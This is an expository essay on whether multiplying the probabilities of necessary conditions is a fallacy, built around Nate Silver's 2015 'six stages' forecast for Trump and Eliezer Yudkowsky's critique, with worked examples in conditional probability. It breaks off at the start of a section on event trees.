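# Is it a fallacy to list several necessary conditions when estimating a risk?

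## Necessary conditions, joint probability and what counts as a fallacy

People estimating how likely an event is often have no statistics to consult, because nothing quite like it has happened before. They can estimate a single probability directly, or they can list the conditions the event requires, give each one a probability, and multiply. For example, a host wondering whether a friend will make it to a wedding abroad might put the chance of the friend getting a visa at 80%, of getting time off work if the visa comes through at 90%, and of a trouble-free journey after that at 95%. The product is about 68%.

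In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing an event's necessary conditions and multiplying their probabilities to reach a misleadingly low estimate. Defenders of the method answer that the arithmetic is correct and that a direct estimate depends on the same conditions without stating them. Judging between the two sides requires some elementary probability and a view of what "fallacy" means, since people use the word in different ways.

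### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one the outcome cannot happen without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the outcome. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the example of holding a lottery ticket, which is necessary for winning but far from sufficient. An uneventful scheduled flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting to Vancouver but not necessary, since one could also go by train, car or horse. Some sets of conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, such as the properties that make a figure a square.

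Complete sets of necessary conditions are hard to find outside geometry. Swartz discusses a philosophy textbook by Thomas White, who tried to list what it takes to hear music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: the machine works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape has music on it, and the user operates the controls correctly. White said these five conditions were jointly sufficient, but Swartz's students kept finding more. The listener must not be deaf, the tape must not be at the end of its reel, and the listener must not die between pressing the button and hearing the music. Swartz could see no practical limit to the additions. He also noticed that a Walkman needs a source of power but not necessarily good batteries, because it can run off a wall socket. White's list was therefore both incomplete and too strict, and there is little reason to expect a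 list for a war or an epidemic to be more accurate.

Necessity in this sense need not follow the order of cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If using the key is necessary for opening the door without force, then the fact that the door was opened without force is sufficient for concluding that someone used the key. The opening is a reason for thinking that someone used the key, but not the reason why they used it. Estimating a probability requires only reasons for thinking something is true, so it is harmless to argue from a later event to an earlier one.

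### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of A once B is known to have happened. Xiao (2025), in *Conditional Probability and Multiplication Rule*, illustrates it with two dice. The chance that the first die shows a six is 1/6. If a friend says the two dice add up to nine, only four rolls remain possible (3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, 6 and 3). The first die shows a six in one of these four, so the chance is now 1/4.

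In symbols, P(A|B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B). A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare moves the denominator to the other side of the equation, which yields the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B)

SOWISO's online textbook *Statistics* gives an everyday example of this. A student's belief that she will study well and pass the exam combines her belief that she will study well with her belief that she will pass if she studies well.

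Some invented numbers make it concrete. Imagine 200 students, of whom 120 study well, and suppose 90 of those 120 pass. Then 120/200 × 90/120 = 90/200, or 0.45. The 120 cancels, and what remains is the share of all students who did both. Now suppose that 36 of these 90 apply for an advanced course:

120/200 × 90/120 × 36/90 = 36/200 = 0.18

The general form for three events is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

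East Tennessee State University's lecture notes *The Definition of Conditional Probability* (2024) state the multiplication rule as a theorem for any number of events. It requires only that all the events before the last have some chance of happening together, since otherwise there would be nothing to condition on. The rule is an identity that holds however the events are related, so no discovery about students or exams could make it false.

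The order is free as well. Queen Mary University of London's *Chain rule* page writes the formula from the last event back to the first. For the students, begin with applications. Say 50 of the 200 apply, 40 of those 50 passed, and 36 of those 40 had studied well:

50/200 × 40/50 × 36/40 = 36/200 = 0.18

The factors were 0.6, 0.75 and 0.4 before, and are 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9 now, but the product is still 0.18. "Studied well" has a probability of 0.6 when it comes first in the list and 0.9 when it comes last, so readers can't interpret the probability given for a condition without knowing which other conditions it assumes.

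Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. P(B|A) then equals P(B), so the probability that both happen is the product of their individual probabilities. *The Chain Rule of Conditional Probabilities*, from the teaching site House of Math, uses the example of births, which mathematicians conventionally treat as independent, with probabilities of 0.514 for a boy and 0.486 for a girl. The chance that a family's first two children are boys and the next two girls is then 0.514 × 0.514 × 0.486 × 0.486, or about 6%.

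Studying well and passing are not independent. Suppose that 20 of the 80 students who did not study well pass anyway, so that 110 of the 200 pass overall. The overall pass rate is then 0.55, compared with 0.75 among those who studied well. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.55 gives 0.33, or 66 students who both studied well and passed, but the true number is 90. The error comes from using the overall pass rate, since the chain rule uses the rate among those who studied well.

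### Upper and lower bounds

The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed conditions hold. This may differ from the probability of the outcome, depending on whether the conditions are necessary, sufficient, both or neither.

Suppose the outcome is a place on the advanced course, which only students who pass and apply can get. Of the 200 students, 40 do both, so the joint probability of the two conditions is 0.20. This is an upper bound on the probability of the outcome, because every student with a place has met both conditions. The bound follows from what the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the extension rule: if one set of possibilities includes another, the larger set cannot be the less probable. They point out that its consequence for combined events holds whether or not the events are independent. If the course has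 30 places and fills them, 10 of the 40 students are turned away. The probability that a student picked at random gets a place is then the joint probability of the conditions multiplied by the probability of the outcome given that every condition holds, which is 0.20 × 30/40 = 0.15.

If the limit on places is removed, everyone who passes and applies gets in. An adviser who lists "studies well, passes, applies" will estimate the probability of getting in as 0.18. Those three conditions are together sufficient for a place, but studying well is not necessary, because four students pass and apply without it. The true probability is 40/200, or 0.20, so the adviser's 0.18 is a lower bound. The four students took an alternative route, which is a way for the outcome to happen even though a listed condition fails. The probability of reaching the outcome by such routes, here 0.02, is the residual probability.

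Both cases fit into one formula:

P(outcome) = P(all conditions) × P(outcome | all conditions) + residual probability

If the conditions are necessary, the probability that the outcome occurs without all of them is zero. If they are sufficient, the probability of the outcome given all of them is one. When they are both necessary and sufficient, the product of the probabilities in the breakdown equals the probability of the outcome.

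If the conditions are neither necessary nor jointly sufficient, their product is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk. Suppose the adviser's three conditions still give 0.18, but the number of places is limited again. With 30 places the true figure is 0.15, so the adviser's estimate is too high. With 38 places it is 0.19, so the estimate is too low. The list alone doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. White's Walkman list has the same defect because it is both incomplete and too strict.

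### Splitting a condition and adding one

Whoever makes a breakdown also decides how finely to cut it. Suppose the exam has a written and an oral part, and a student must pass both. Of the 120 who studied well, 100 pass the written part, and 90 of those 100 pass the oral too. "Passes the exam" can then become two conditions:

120/200 × 100/120 × 90/100 × 36/90 = 36/200 = 0.18

The new count, 100, is the denominator of one fraction and the numerator of the other, so it cancels. The old factor of 0.75 has become roughly 0.83 × 0.9. If the exam were split into twenty questions, the correct product would still be 0.18. But each part must be at least as probable as the whole was, and is usually more probable, so the person making the estimate has to supply numbers that high.

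Adding a new requirement is different. Say the course charges a fee, and 27 of the 36 students can pay it. The product falls to 27/200, or 0.135. Because no probability exceeds one, a further condition lowers the product unless that condition is certain given the others. Whether the lower number is a better estimate depends on whether the fee is really required. If nobody gets a place without paying, a breakdown that ignored the fee left out a real obstacle. If the course waives the fee for students who cannot afford it, 0.135 is the probability of getting a place and being able to pay, which is a narrower outcome than getting a place.

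The two operations look the same because each turns a list of three conditions into a list of four. The length of a list therefore does not indicate whether the product of its probabilities should be small.

People often overlook that an added requirement cannot raise a probability. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken and, as a student, deeply concerned with social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

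### Three meanings of "fallacy"

In its strictest use, "fallacy" means an invalid form of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives "denying the antecedent" as a standard case. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet; it did not rain; so the street is dry." This is invalid because something else, such as a burst pipe, could have wet the street, and the form is invalid whatever the topic. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* classes the conjunction fallacy as a formal fallacy of probability theory, because it violates the rule that if A implies B, B cannot be less probable than A. To show that a breakdown of a risk into necessary conditions commits a formal fallacy, a critic has to find an invalid step in it, such as multiplying unconditional probabilities for events that are not independent. Resemblance to an invalid form is not enough, because,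 as the philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out, valid arguments can fit invalid forms too.

Many philosophers mean something more psychological by "fallacy". *Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues* (Gabbay and Woods, 2009) summarises the traditional view that a fallacy is an error that people in general find attractive and tend to repeat even after someone has explained it to them. Ralph Johnson, one of the founders of informal logic, thought attractiveness too subjective, since an argument that fools one person may not fool another. He required instead that the mistake be frequent enough to deserve attention. The *Fallacies* page on the forum LessWrong similarly defines a fallacy as a mode of thought that, according to the person calling it a fallacy, easily leads us into error.

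A theorem cannot settle whether a procedure is a fallacy, because a mathematically valid procedure can still produce errors when most people use it. The relevant evidence is how often people err with it, how badly, and what they would have done instead. Gabbay and Woods argue that several of the fallacies listed in textbooks, including hasty generalisation, are often sensible strategies for people short of time and information. They deny that reasoning is fallacious just because it is common, tempting and not strictly valid.

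In the third and looser use, probably the most common in online argument, "fallacy" is a label for a pattern of reasoning that deserves suspicion. Douglas Walton's theory of fallacies deals with patterns that people use fairly on some occasions and fallaciously on others. Each pattern comes with critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, these include whether the person is an expert in the subject and whether they were speaking in a professional capacity. Good answers create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, which later information may overturn, while a bad answer cancels it. The label is useful if people go on to ask these questions. Otherwise it can lead to mistakes, such as dismissing a statement by Einstein about relativity as a mere "argument from authority", the example on the LessWrong page.

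The term "multiple-stage fallacy" has raised the same worry. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* calls it a "purported" fallacy with an "alleged" problem. Under a repost of Yudkowsky's original text, one reader objected that the label lets a critic point to a breakdown into stages instead of arguing against it. Another asked whether the fallacy is analysing an event by stages at all, or only making the particular mistakes Yudkowsky went on to describe.

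## The charge and the election forecast that prompted it

The label grew out of a forecast about the 2016 American presidential election. In the summer of 2015, Donald Trump led the polls among seventeen candidates for the Republican nomination. That August, Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting Barack Obama's victories, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on his website FiveThirtyEight and put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%.

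### Six stages at 50% each

The states vote one after another, and the candidates win delegates to a summer convention. In 2016 a candidate needed 1,237 delegates to win on the first ballot. If nobody had that many, HuffPost explained, many delegates would become free to vote for anyone.

Silver divided this process into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. The last column of the table shows the product of the probabilities up to each stage.

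| Stage | What it involved | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Keeping attention in a crowded field | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | Voters look harder at each candidate's weaknesses | 50% | 25% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | The first two states vote | 50% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | Rivals drop out and the field narrows | 50% | 6.3% |
| Delegate accumulation | The remaining states vote | 50% | 3.1% |
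| Endgame | Party leaders may try to block the nomination | 50% | 1.6% |

Silver later explained why he had been so doubtful, in a talk reported in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver* (Darrow, 2016). His team had assumed that heavy television coverage was inflating Trump's support, and that he was a factional candidate, like Pat Buchanan or Ron Paul, who would stall at 20% to 30% of the vote. They had also expected the party establishment to stop him.

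Silver raised his estimate slowly. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'* reports that in November 2015 he put Trump's chances at above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent", and that in December he added a note to the August article saying the hardest hurdles were still to come. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he was at 12% or 13% by early January. Even if the first two stages count as passed by then, the original numbers implied only about a 6% chance of passing the other four. So Silver had raised his probabilities for stages that had not happened yet, presumably because Trump had done better than expected.

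By the middle of March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Two remained, and at 50% each they gave him a 25% chance. Prices on prediction markets implied a much higher chance. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. In *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries* (2016), the economist David Rothschild, who combines prices from several such markets, reports that Trump's chance was 74% on the morning of 15 March and 80% that night, after five more states had voted.

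### Yudkowsky's three complaints

Yudkowsky posted his criticism on Facebook that month. He had previously called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", but changed the name after someone pointed out that it was confusing. The old name describes breaking an arbitrary event into apparent stages and warning the audience about the conjunction fallacy, so that the event seems very improbable. He thought people who do this usually make three mistakes.

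Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. He suspected that Silver, in judging the delegate stage, had pictured Trump as he looked in August 2015, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already survived months of scrutiny and won early states. Silver knew about conditional probability, so Yudkowsky adds a psychological explanation: people change their minds much more when something surprising happens than when they merely imagine it happening. Silver's revisions fit this explanation, since his January figure took account of successes that he could only imagine in August.

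The next complaint is that people overlook alternative routes and so treat every listed stage as necessary. Yudkowsky had often seen this mistake elsewhere but did not think it mattered much to Silver's forecast.

The last complaint is that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a longer list produces a lower answer whatever the event is. Someone who gives 80% to every condition gets 51% after three conditions, 33% after five and 11% after ten. Yudkowsky suggested that matching the market's 74% would take something like 90% for Trump collecting enough delegates and 80% for him then winning the convention. He thought such numbers would sound overconfident without a market price to back them up, especially to people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Readers of the post disagreed about whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence. It can be both,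 because multiplying factors that are each too cautious gives a product that is too extreme.

He added that a "motivated skeptic", someone who wants the answer to be low, will be tempted to list more stages. He did not accuse Silver of this in the post, but others came close. Sam Wang, who analysed polls at Princeton, thought FiveThirtyEight had plainly disliked Trump and had therefore resisted the evidence. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), he said the gradual retreat from the six stages appeared to be motivated reasoning. Silver said instead that he had "over-learned" a lesson from four years earlier, when he criticised experts for writing off Herman Cain, another unconventional Republican, and Cain dropped out a month later. Either explanation would lead to a low estimate for Trump, so the forecast alone cannot show which is right.

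Yudkowsky's closing advice went well beyond the three complaints. He wrote that he had never reasoned this way himself and recommended that nobody else do so. A later wiki entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, quotes him as calling the method "a doomed methodology" that even Silver could not get away with.

### Judging the forecast by one win and one price

Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so his win could not refute the forecast. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* made this point but still considered Silver's number far too low. The win is some evidence against the forecast. If a reader in August 2015 had trusted Silver's 2% and another forecaster's 20% equally, they should have favoured the second forecaster by ten to one after the win, because it was ten times as probable on the second forecast. That large shift depends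 on having a rival forecast, and it doesn't show which part of Silver's reasoning went wrong.

The market price is more useful here because it concerns only the last two stages. If Silver meant each 50% as the probability of a stage given the earlier ones, his multiplication was correct, and his forecast for a candidate who had passed four stages was 25%, while the market put it at 74%. If he meant the probability of each stage as seen from August, he could multiply them only if the stages were independent. Someone who accepts the market price has to conclude that Silver made a mistake on either reading, so Yudkowsky could make his case without knowing which one was right.

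But traders in March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also how he had passed them, who his remaining rivals were and how many delegates each one had. A forecaster in August has to average over all the ways a candidate might get that far, including some that would leave him weak. That average may have been well below 74%, with Trump getting through in an unusually strong position, but one campaign isn't enough to tell.

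The price was also unstable. According to HuffPost, it dropped sharply after Trump lost Iowa in February, recovered to about 81% by the end of that month, stayed in the 70s for most of March, and then fell by 19 points in a week around the Wisconsin primary. Athavaley (2016) reported for Reuters, in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*, that the price on another market, PredictIt, fell from 67% to 44% in the week before 1 April. If the post had appeared two weeks later, the contrast with 25% would have been less striking. But 44% is still well above 25%, so the criticism does not depend on the date chosen.

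A price for the nomination also doesn't show how the chance divides between the two stages. Yudkowsky guessed 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. The wiki entry swaps these figures, which leaves the product the same. But the markets had priced the parts separately. After the votes of 15 March, Rothschild reported a 64% chance that Trump would win on the first ballot and a 36% chance of a second ballot. The 36% included a 16% chance that Trump would win anyway.

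If passing the delegate stage means arriving with a majority, its probability in the market was closer to 64% than to 80% or 90%. A fifth of Trump's total chance, 16 points out of 80, came from winning without a majority, an alternative route that was larger than the post allowed for. The wiki entry also treats the forecast as an example of alternative routes, but its reason is that Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place. None of this justifies the 25%, because the 64% for a first-ballot win is alone more than twice as high.

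How much would it have helped to get the last two stages right? Suppose Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the market's 74% for the last two together:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.046

The forecast would have been about 5% instead of 2%, which is nearly three times as high, but Trump would still have been a long shot. Yudkowsky accepted that a low probability might have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The market price is evidence against two of Silver's six numbers, but most of the pessimism came from the other four.

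### What Silver thought had gone wrong

Silver wrote two explanations in May 2016. In the first, he said that FiveThirtyEight had "basically got the Republican race wrong" and discussed the party's institutional weakness, the volume of media coverage and Republican voters' tribal loyalties. He was harder on himself in the second, which Business Insider covered in *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He wrote that bad luck was only part of the explanation. He had made a big mistake by relying on educated guesses instead of a statistical model, and the early forecasts had been overconfident. He still argued that a single event is a poor test of a probability. The usual test is calibration, meaning whether the things a forecaster calls 2% likely happen about 2% of the time.

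According to Morris, Silver also regretted turning "subjective odds" into percentages, because this suggested more precision than he had. A proper model would have had little data. The modern nomination system dates only from 1972, and Silver told WNYC Studios that it had produced 10 to 15 contests, depending on how one counts, whereas in sport he could say that something had not happened in a thousand games.

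Silver later suggested that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting figure. He had compared Trump with six or eight earlier candidates, all of whom lost. The simplest way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, it gives 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight. This estimate uses no stages and is at least five times the 2% he got from the breakdown. To reach the same range with the market's combined 74% for the last two stages, he would have needed a little over 60% for each of the first four.

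Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model but was suspicious of the revised figure, which he thought was high enough to be less embarrassing and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost. He had a point, because with only six or eight cases, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. For example, starting from seventeen equal candidates would have given about 6%.

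Silver discussed this again in a 2017 interview for Harvard's newspaper, Pazzanese's *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*. He could forgive scepticism in June 2015, when Trump entered the race, but he faulted himself and others for still being sceptical in November, after Trump had survived so much. He said they had been "winging it" and had grown attached to a narrative. Anyone who forms a view in August and doesn't revise it enough as results come in has trouble with conditioning, even when the evidence is available. Yudkowsky described a harder version of the task, in which the forecaster has to make the revision before anything has happened.

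In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (2016), Yaneer and Taeer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute complained that Silver had blamed politics and the difficulty of the subject without admitting that his calculation was flawed. They argued that he had treated the nomination like six coin tosses in a row, even though whatever gets a candidate through one stage tends to help with the others, and winning creates momentum. They also objected that failing one stage need not end a campaign. Trump lost in Iowa, for example, but within a month the markets put his chances above 80%.

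Their most original argument applies the breakdown to the other candidates, who also have to attract attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and so on. If each of the seventeen candidates had a 50% chance at each of six stages, each would have a 1.6% chance of the nomination, and the chances would add up to about 27%. But somebody had to win, so they should add up to nearly 100%. Silver could reply that he chose 50% for reasons peculiar to Trump, and that he would have given a more conventional candidate better odds. The argument therefore does not prove that he contradicted himself, but he could have checked his estimate by putting Trump's main rivals through the same six stages and seeing whether the total came near 100%.

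Scientific American agreed with the Bar-Yams and added that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. That would be harmless if Silver raised the probabilities when he used more stages, as correct arithmetic requires. But he might have assigned 50% to each stage however many there were, in which case four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance and eight would have given him 0.4%.

### Objections to the name

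The reader was right to ask whether the fallacy is the method itself or only certain mistakes. The post's definition covers anyone who lists stages, gives them probabilities, multiplies, and ends up with a small number. That includes the calculation for the students who studied well, passed and applied, which correctly gives 18%. Since the definition includes correct calculations, fitting it does not by itself show that a calculation is wrong.

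The wiki entry is more careful. It calls the fallacy "purported" and says that Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in advance, and that his error was probably in assigning 50% to each of the last two stages. But it still advises giving up the method altogether. It also belongs to a group of pages on fallacies, under a heading which explains that calling something a fallacy means saying that people "shouldn't think like that". The three complaints support that recommendation only if people cannot learn to avoid the mistakes, or if some other method would serve them better.

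The other objection, that critics can use the label instead of an argument, applies to the post's treatment of one estimate. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics will work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in a blog post titled *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. One reader still thought that he had probably slipped somewhere, because conditioning some thirty probabilities on one another is daunting. He may well have, but that is a reason to look through the list for the number that should be higher. Kaufman granted that it is hard to imagine a run of earlier successes, and that people should take such estimates less seriously for that reason.

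Nobody has measured how often the error occurs. The post relies on two cases and on Yudkowsky's experience of others. One reader saw no particular evidence that the problem was common and worried more about people who are too confident in flimsy models. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used breakdowns all the time. That recollection and the post's two cases are all anecdotes. People may also make the opposite error. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) connects the charge with an alleged tendency not to multiply the probabilities of independent events at all, which would make long chains look more probable than they are.

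Kaufman asked for more examples and offered one, the conversion funnel. Businesses estimate the share of people who will continue from each step toward a purchase to the next, then multiply the shares. He said the results are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. Funnels are an easy case, though, because a business can count how many of the people who reached each step went on to the next. Its percentages are therefore already conditional, and it doesn't need to imagine being surprised. Silver had at most fifteen past nominations to consult, and no earlier candidate who resembled Trump had got far enough to show what usually happens next.

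## The first error: treating the conditions as unrelated

Multiplying Silver's six 50% estimates is correct only if the stages are independent, and the Bar-Yams objected that they are not. The conditions in most breakdowns are related too, because one underlying fact often affects several of them.

### A strong candidate or a weak one

An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know what sort of candidate he is looking at. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong and would pass each stage with probability 90%. Otherwise the candidate is weak and would pass each stage with probability 40%. For any single stage the forecaster's probability is then 50%:

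0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

He would therefore write down the same six numbers as Silver. But his probability that the candidate passes all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11

or about 11%, which is seven times 1.6%.

The candidate's strength is a common factor, an underlying fact that makes several conditions more or less likely together. A strong candidate is 2.25 times as likely as a weak one to pass a stage (0.9 divided by 0.4), so each pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is strong by 2.25. The odds start at 1 to 4. The table follows a candidate who keeps passing.

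| Stage | Chance that the candidate is strong, given the passes so far | Chance of passing this stage | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11.0% |

After four passes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 0.83 × 0.87, or about 72%, close to the market's 74% for Trump. Silver's 50% for each stage and the market's price could therefore both have been right, and the only error could have been multiplying the stages as if they were unrelated. The model doesn't prove this, since anyone can choose inputs afterwards that reproduce a market price.

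The size of the effect depends on how much the possible candidates' pass rates differ. For two stages, the joint probability equals the square of the average pass rate plus the variance of the pass rate (its average squared distance from the average). Here the variance is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, so the joint probability is 0.25 + 0.04, the 29% in the table. That is only 16% more than the simple product of 25%, but by the sixth stage the true probability is seven times the simple product.

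Suppose instead that the two types are equally likely and pass each stage with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The overall chance of passing any one stage is still 50%, but the chance of passing all six is now 1.8%, hardly more than if the stages were independent. At the other extreme, if half of all candidates pass every stage and the other half pass none, the chance of passing all six is 50%. A reader who sees only the six individual probabilities can't tell which of these results is right.

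When conditions are related, their joint probability can also be lower than the product of their separate probabilities. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) describes a project that either of two people can veto. One wants it only in one state of the world and the other only in the opposite state, so they almost never both approve. A third person must decide whether to put in the initial effort, which pays off only in the first state. If she has a 70% reliable sign of that state, she may multiply 0.7 for the state, 0.7 for one approval and 0.3 for the other, and get about 15%. The true chance is close to zero. Treating conditions as unrelated underestimates the probability of an outcome only when hidden facts push the conditions in the same direction.

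### Why imagined successes move beliefs too little

The forecaster in the model knows exactly how much each pass should change his mind, but real forecasters have to judge it. Yudkowsky suspected that they change their minds too little when they only imagine a success. He had no experiment to cite in 2016, but economists have since run one.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, used two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer picked one bag at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many balls of each colour each bag held, and had to give the probability that the computer had picked bag A. One group saw the ball before answering. A second group had not seen it and answered for a colour they were told to imagine. A third group answered for both colours side by side. The correct answer for a given colour is the same for all three groups.

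Participants who imagined a single colour gave answers that were over 50% further from the correct ones than the answers of people who had seen the ball, and they moved too little from their starting point of 50%. The difference was larger when the colour was strong evidence. Doing well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check their first impulse, did not help. When the researchers asked academic economists to predict the result, most expected that thinking through the possibilities in advance would reduce errors or leave them unchanged.

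Considering both colours together removed the extra error when the two bags mirrored each other, but made no difference when they did not. Someone working down a list of conditions usually imagines only success at each one, which resembles the single-colour task. But the experiment involved one draw and bags with known contents, whereas a forecaster has to imagine several successes in a row without knowing how strongly each should count. The researchers also left out weak evidence, to which people sometimes overreact.

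Small failures of imagination can add up to a large error over six stages. Suppose the forecaster knows about conditional probability and has identified the common factor, which is whether the candidate is strong or weak. But each time he imagines the candidate passing a stage, he multiplies his odds that the candidate is strong by 1.5 when he should multiply them by 2.25. He then estimates a 4.8% chance of passing all six stages. That is better than the 1.6% he would get by ignoring the relation between stages, but less than half of the correct 11%. For the last two stages after four passes, he estimates 49% when the correct figure is 72%.

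Ellis and Spiegler review other experiments with the same pattern, in which people can use the information an event provides, but many don't until the event has happened. In one kind of auction, bidders have separate clues about what an object is worth, and winning suggests that the other bidders had less favourable clues. People who submit sealed bids tend to overlook this and pay too much. They do better when they can watch their rivals bid. Committee members should consider how the others must vote for their own vote to decide the result, but they mostly don't until they see those votes. Traders learn from a price they have observed but neglect what they could learn from a hypothetical one.

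Ellis and Spiegler also prove that a person who draws no inferences from events she has not observed treats any two such events as independent, given what she has observed. A forecaster in August has not observed any of the six stages. If he reasons like this person, he multiplies unconditional probabilities, which was Yudkowsky's main complaint. If he draws some inference from imagined events, but too little, he commits the subtler error that Yudkowsky described next. The two errors therefore differ only in degree. Participants in the ball experiment were less extreme than the person in the proof, because they did learn something from colours they imagined.

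Someone who reasons this way also tends to make forecasts that are inconsistent over time. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates he expects to hold after the next result. For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 25% chance of passing two stages, and expect to raise the candidate's overall chance of winning to 12% if she passes both. If failing either stage would end her campaign, his estimate today should be 0.25 × 0.12, or 3%. If he has said 1.6%, at least one of his numbers is wrong. This check is easy, but it relies on another imagined update, so the 12% may also be too low.

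It may help to ask why the imagined success would have happened. The reader who suspected a slip in Kaufman's estimate of cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) did this. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. The reader pointed out that if this did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody had developed the technology for revival. He thought that nine out of ten of the remaining probabilities of failure would fall. By asking why the condition might hold, he found a common factor that he could easily have missed if he had only assumed the condition held.

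### Success as evidence for a rival's view

According to an argument from the forum LessWrong, people usually break a claim into conditions because they disagree with someone who thinks the outcome is likely. If the early conditions then unexpectedly hold, this is evidence for that person's overall view, and so for their predictions about the later conditions.

Suppose a forecaster's own view gives each condition a 30% chance, and a rival's view gives each one 90%. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's view is right, so the odds on it are 1 to 9. Each condition that holds is three times as probable on the rival's view, so it triples the odds. They go to 1 to 3, then to 1 to 1, and after three conditions to 3 to 1. The probability of the fourth condition should now be

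0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

although the forecaster's own reasoning still gives 30%.

The mathematics is the same as for the strong candidate, with "the rival is right" as the common factor. But this factor is harder to use, because the forecaster may not know the rival's reasons. In the LessWrong argument, he is like a trader who bets against the market price of Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses money each time. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the price of Boeing. His reasons for the four bets may be unrelated, and he has learned nothing about how to value Boeing, but he now has reason to trust the market more than himself. The forecaster has to reason this way about losses he has only imagined, which is difficult.

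The same argument uses a mathematical result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It revises these probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. If a simple program prints one statement after another, all consistent with the axioms, the inductor's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the list grows. This holds even if the statements have no logical bearing on one another, each had a low probability at first, and the inductor has no explanation for the program's reliability.

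The theorem is about the long run, and it gives no reason to expect much trust after five or six statements, the usual length of a breakdown. It also assumes that the program never prints anything inconsistent with the axioms, a guarantee no human rival offers. So it supports the idea that one can rationally defer to a source without knowing its reasons, but it doesn't support any particular number.

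A rival's success on one subject is also only limited evidence that he is right about another. An engineer may be right that a machine will work and that it will be cheap, and still know nothing about whether voters will allow it. Early conditions also count in the rival's favor only where the two sides disagreed. If both gave a condition 90%, its success is no reason to trust the rival more. And because almost every outcome has some confident advocate, the forecaster has to decide in advance which rival to consider and how much to trust him. Even so, people who answer one question optimistically often answer the next one optimistically too, as reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI takeover did, which suggests that general outlooks influence the answers to separate questions. In practice, the forecaster can ask the rival for his own probability for every condition, without needing his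 reasons for the calculation.

### Event trees and common-cause failure

Unlike election forecasters, who face a new set of facts every four years, engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have used data on breakdowns in the same kinds of machine for half a century. They have had to account for common factors from the start.

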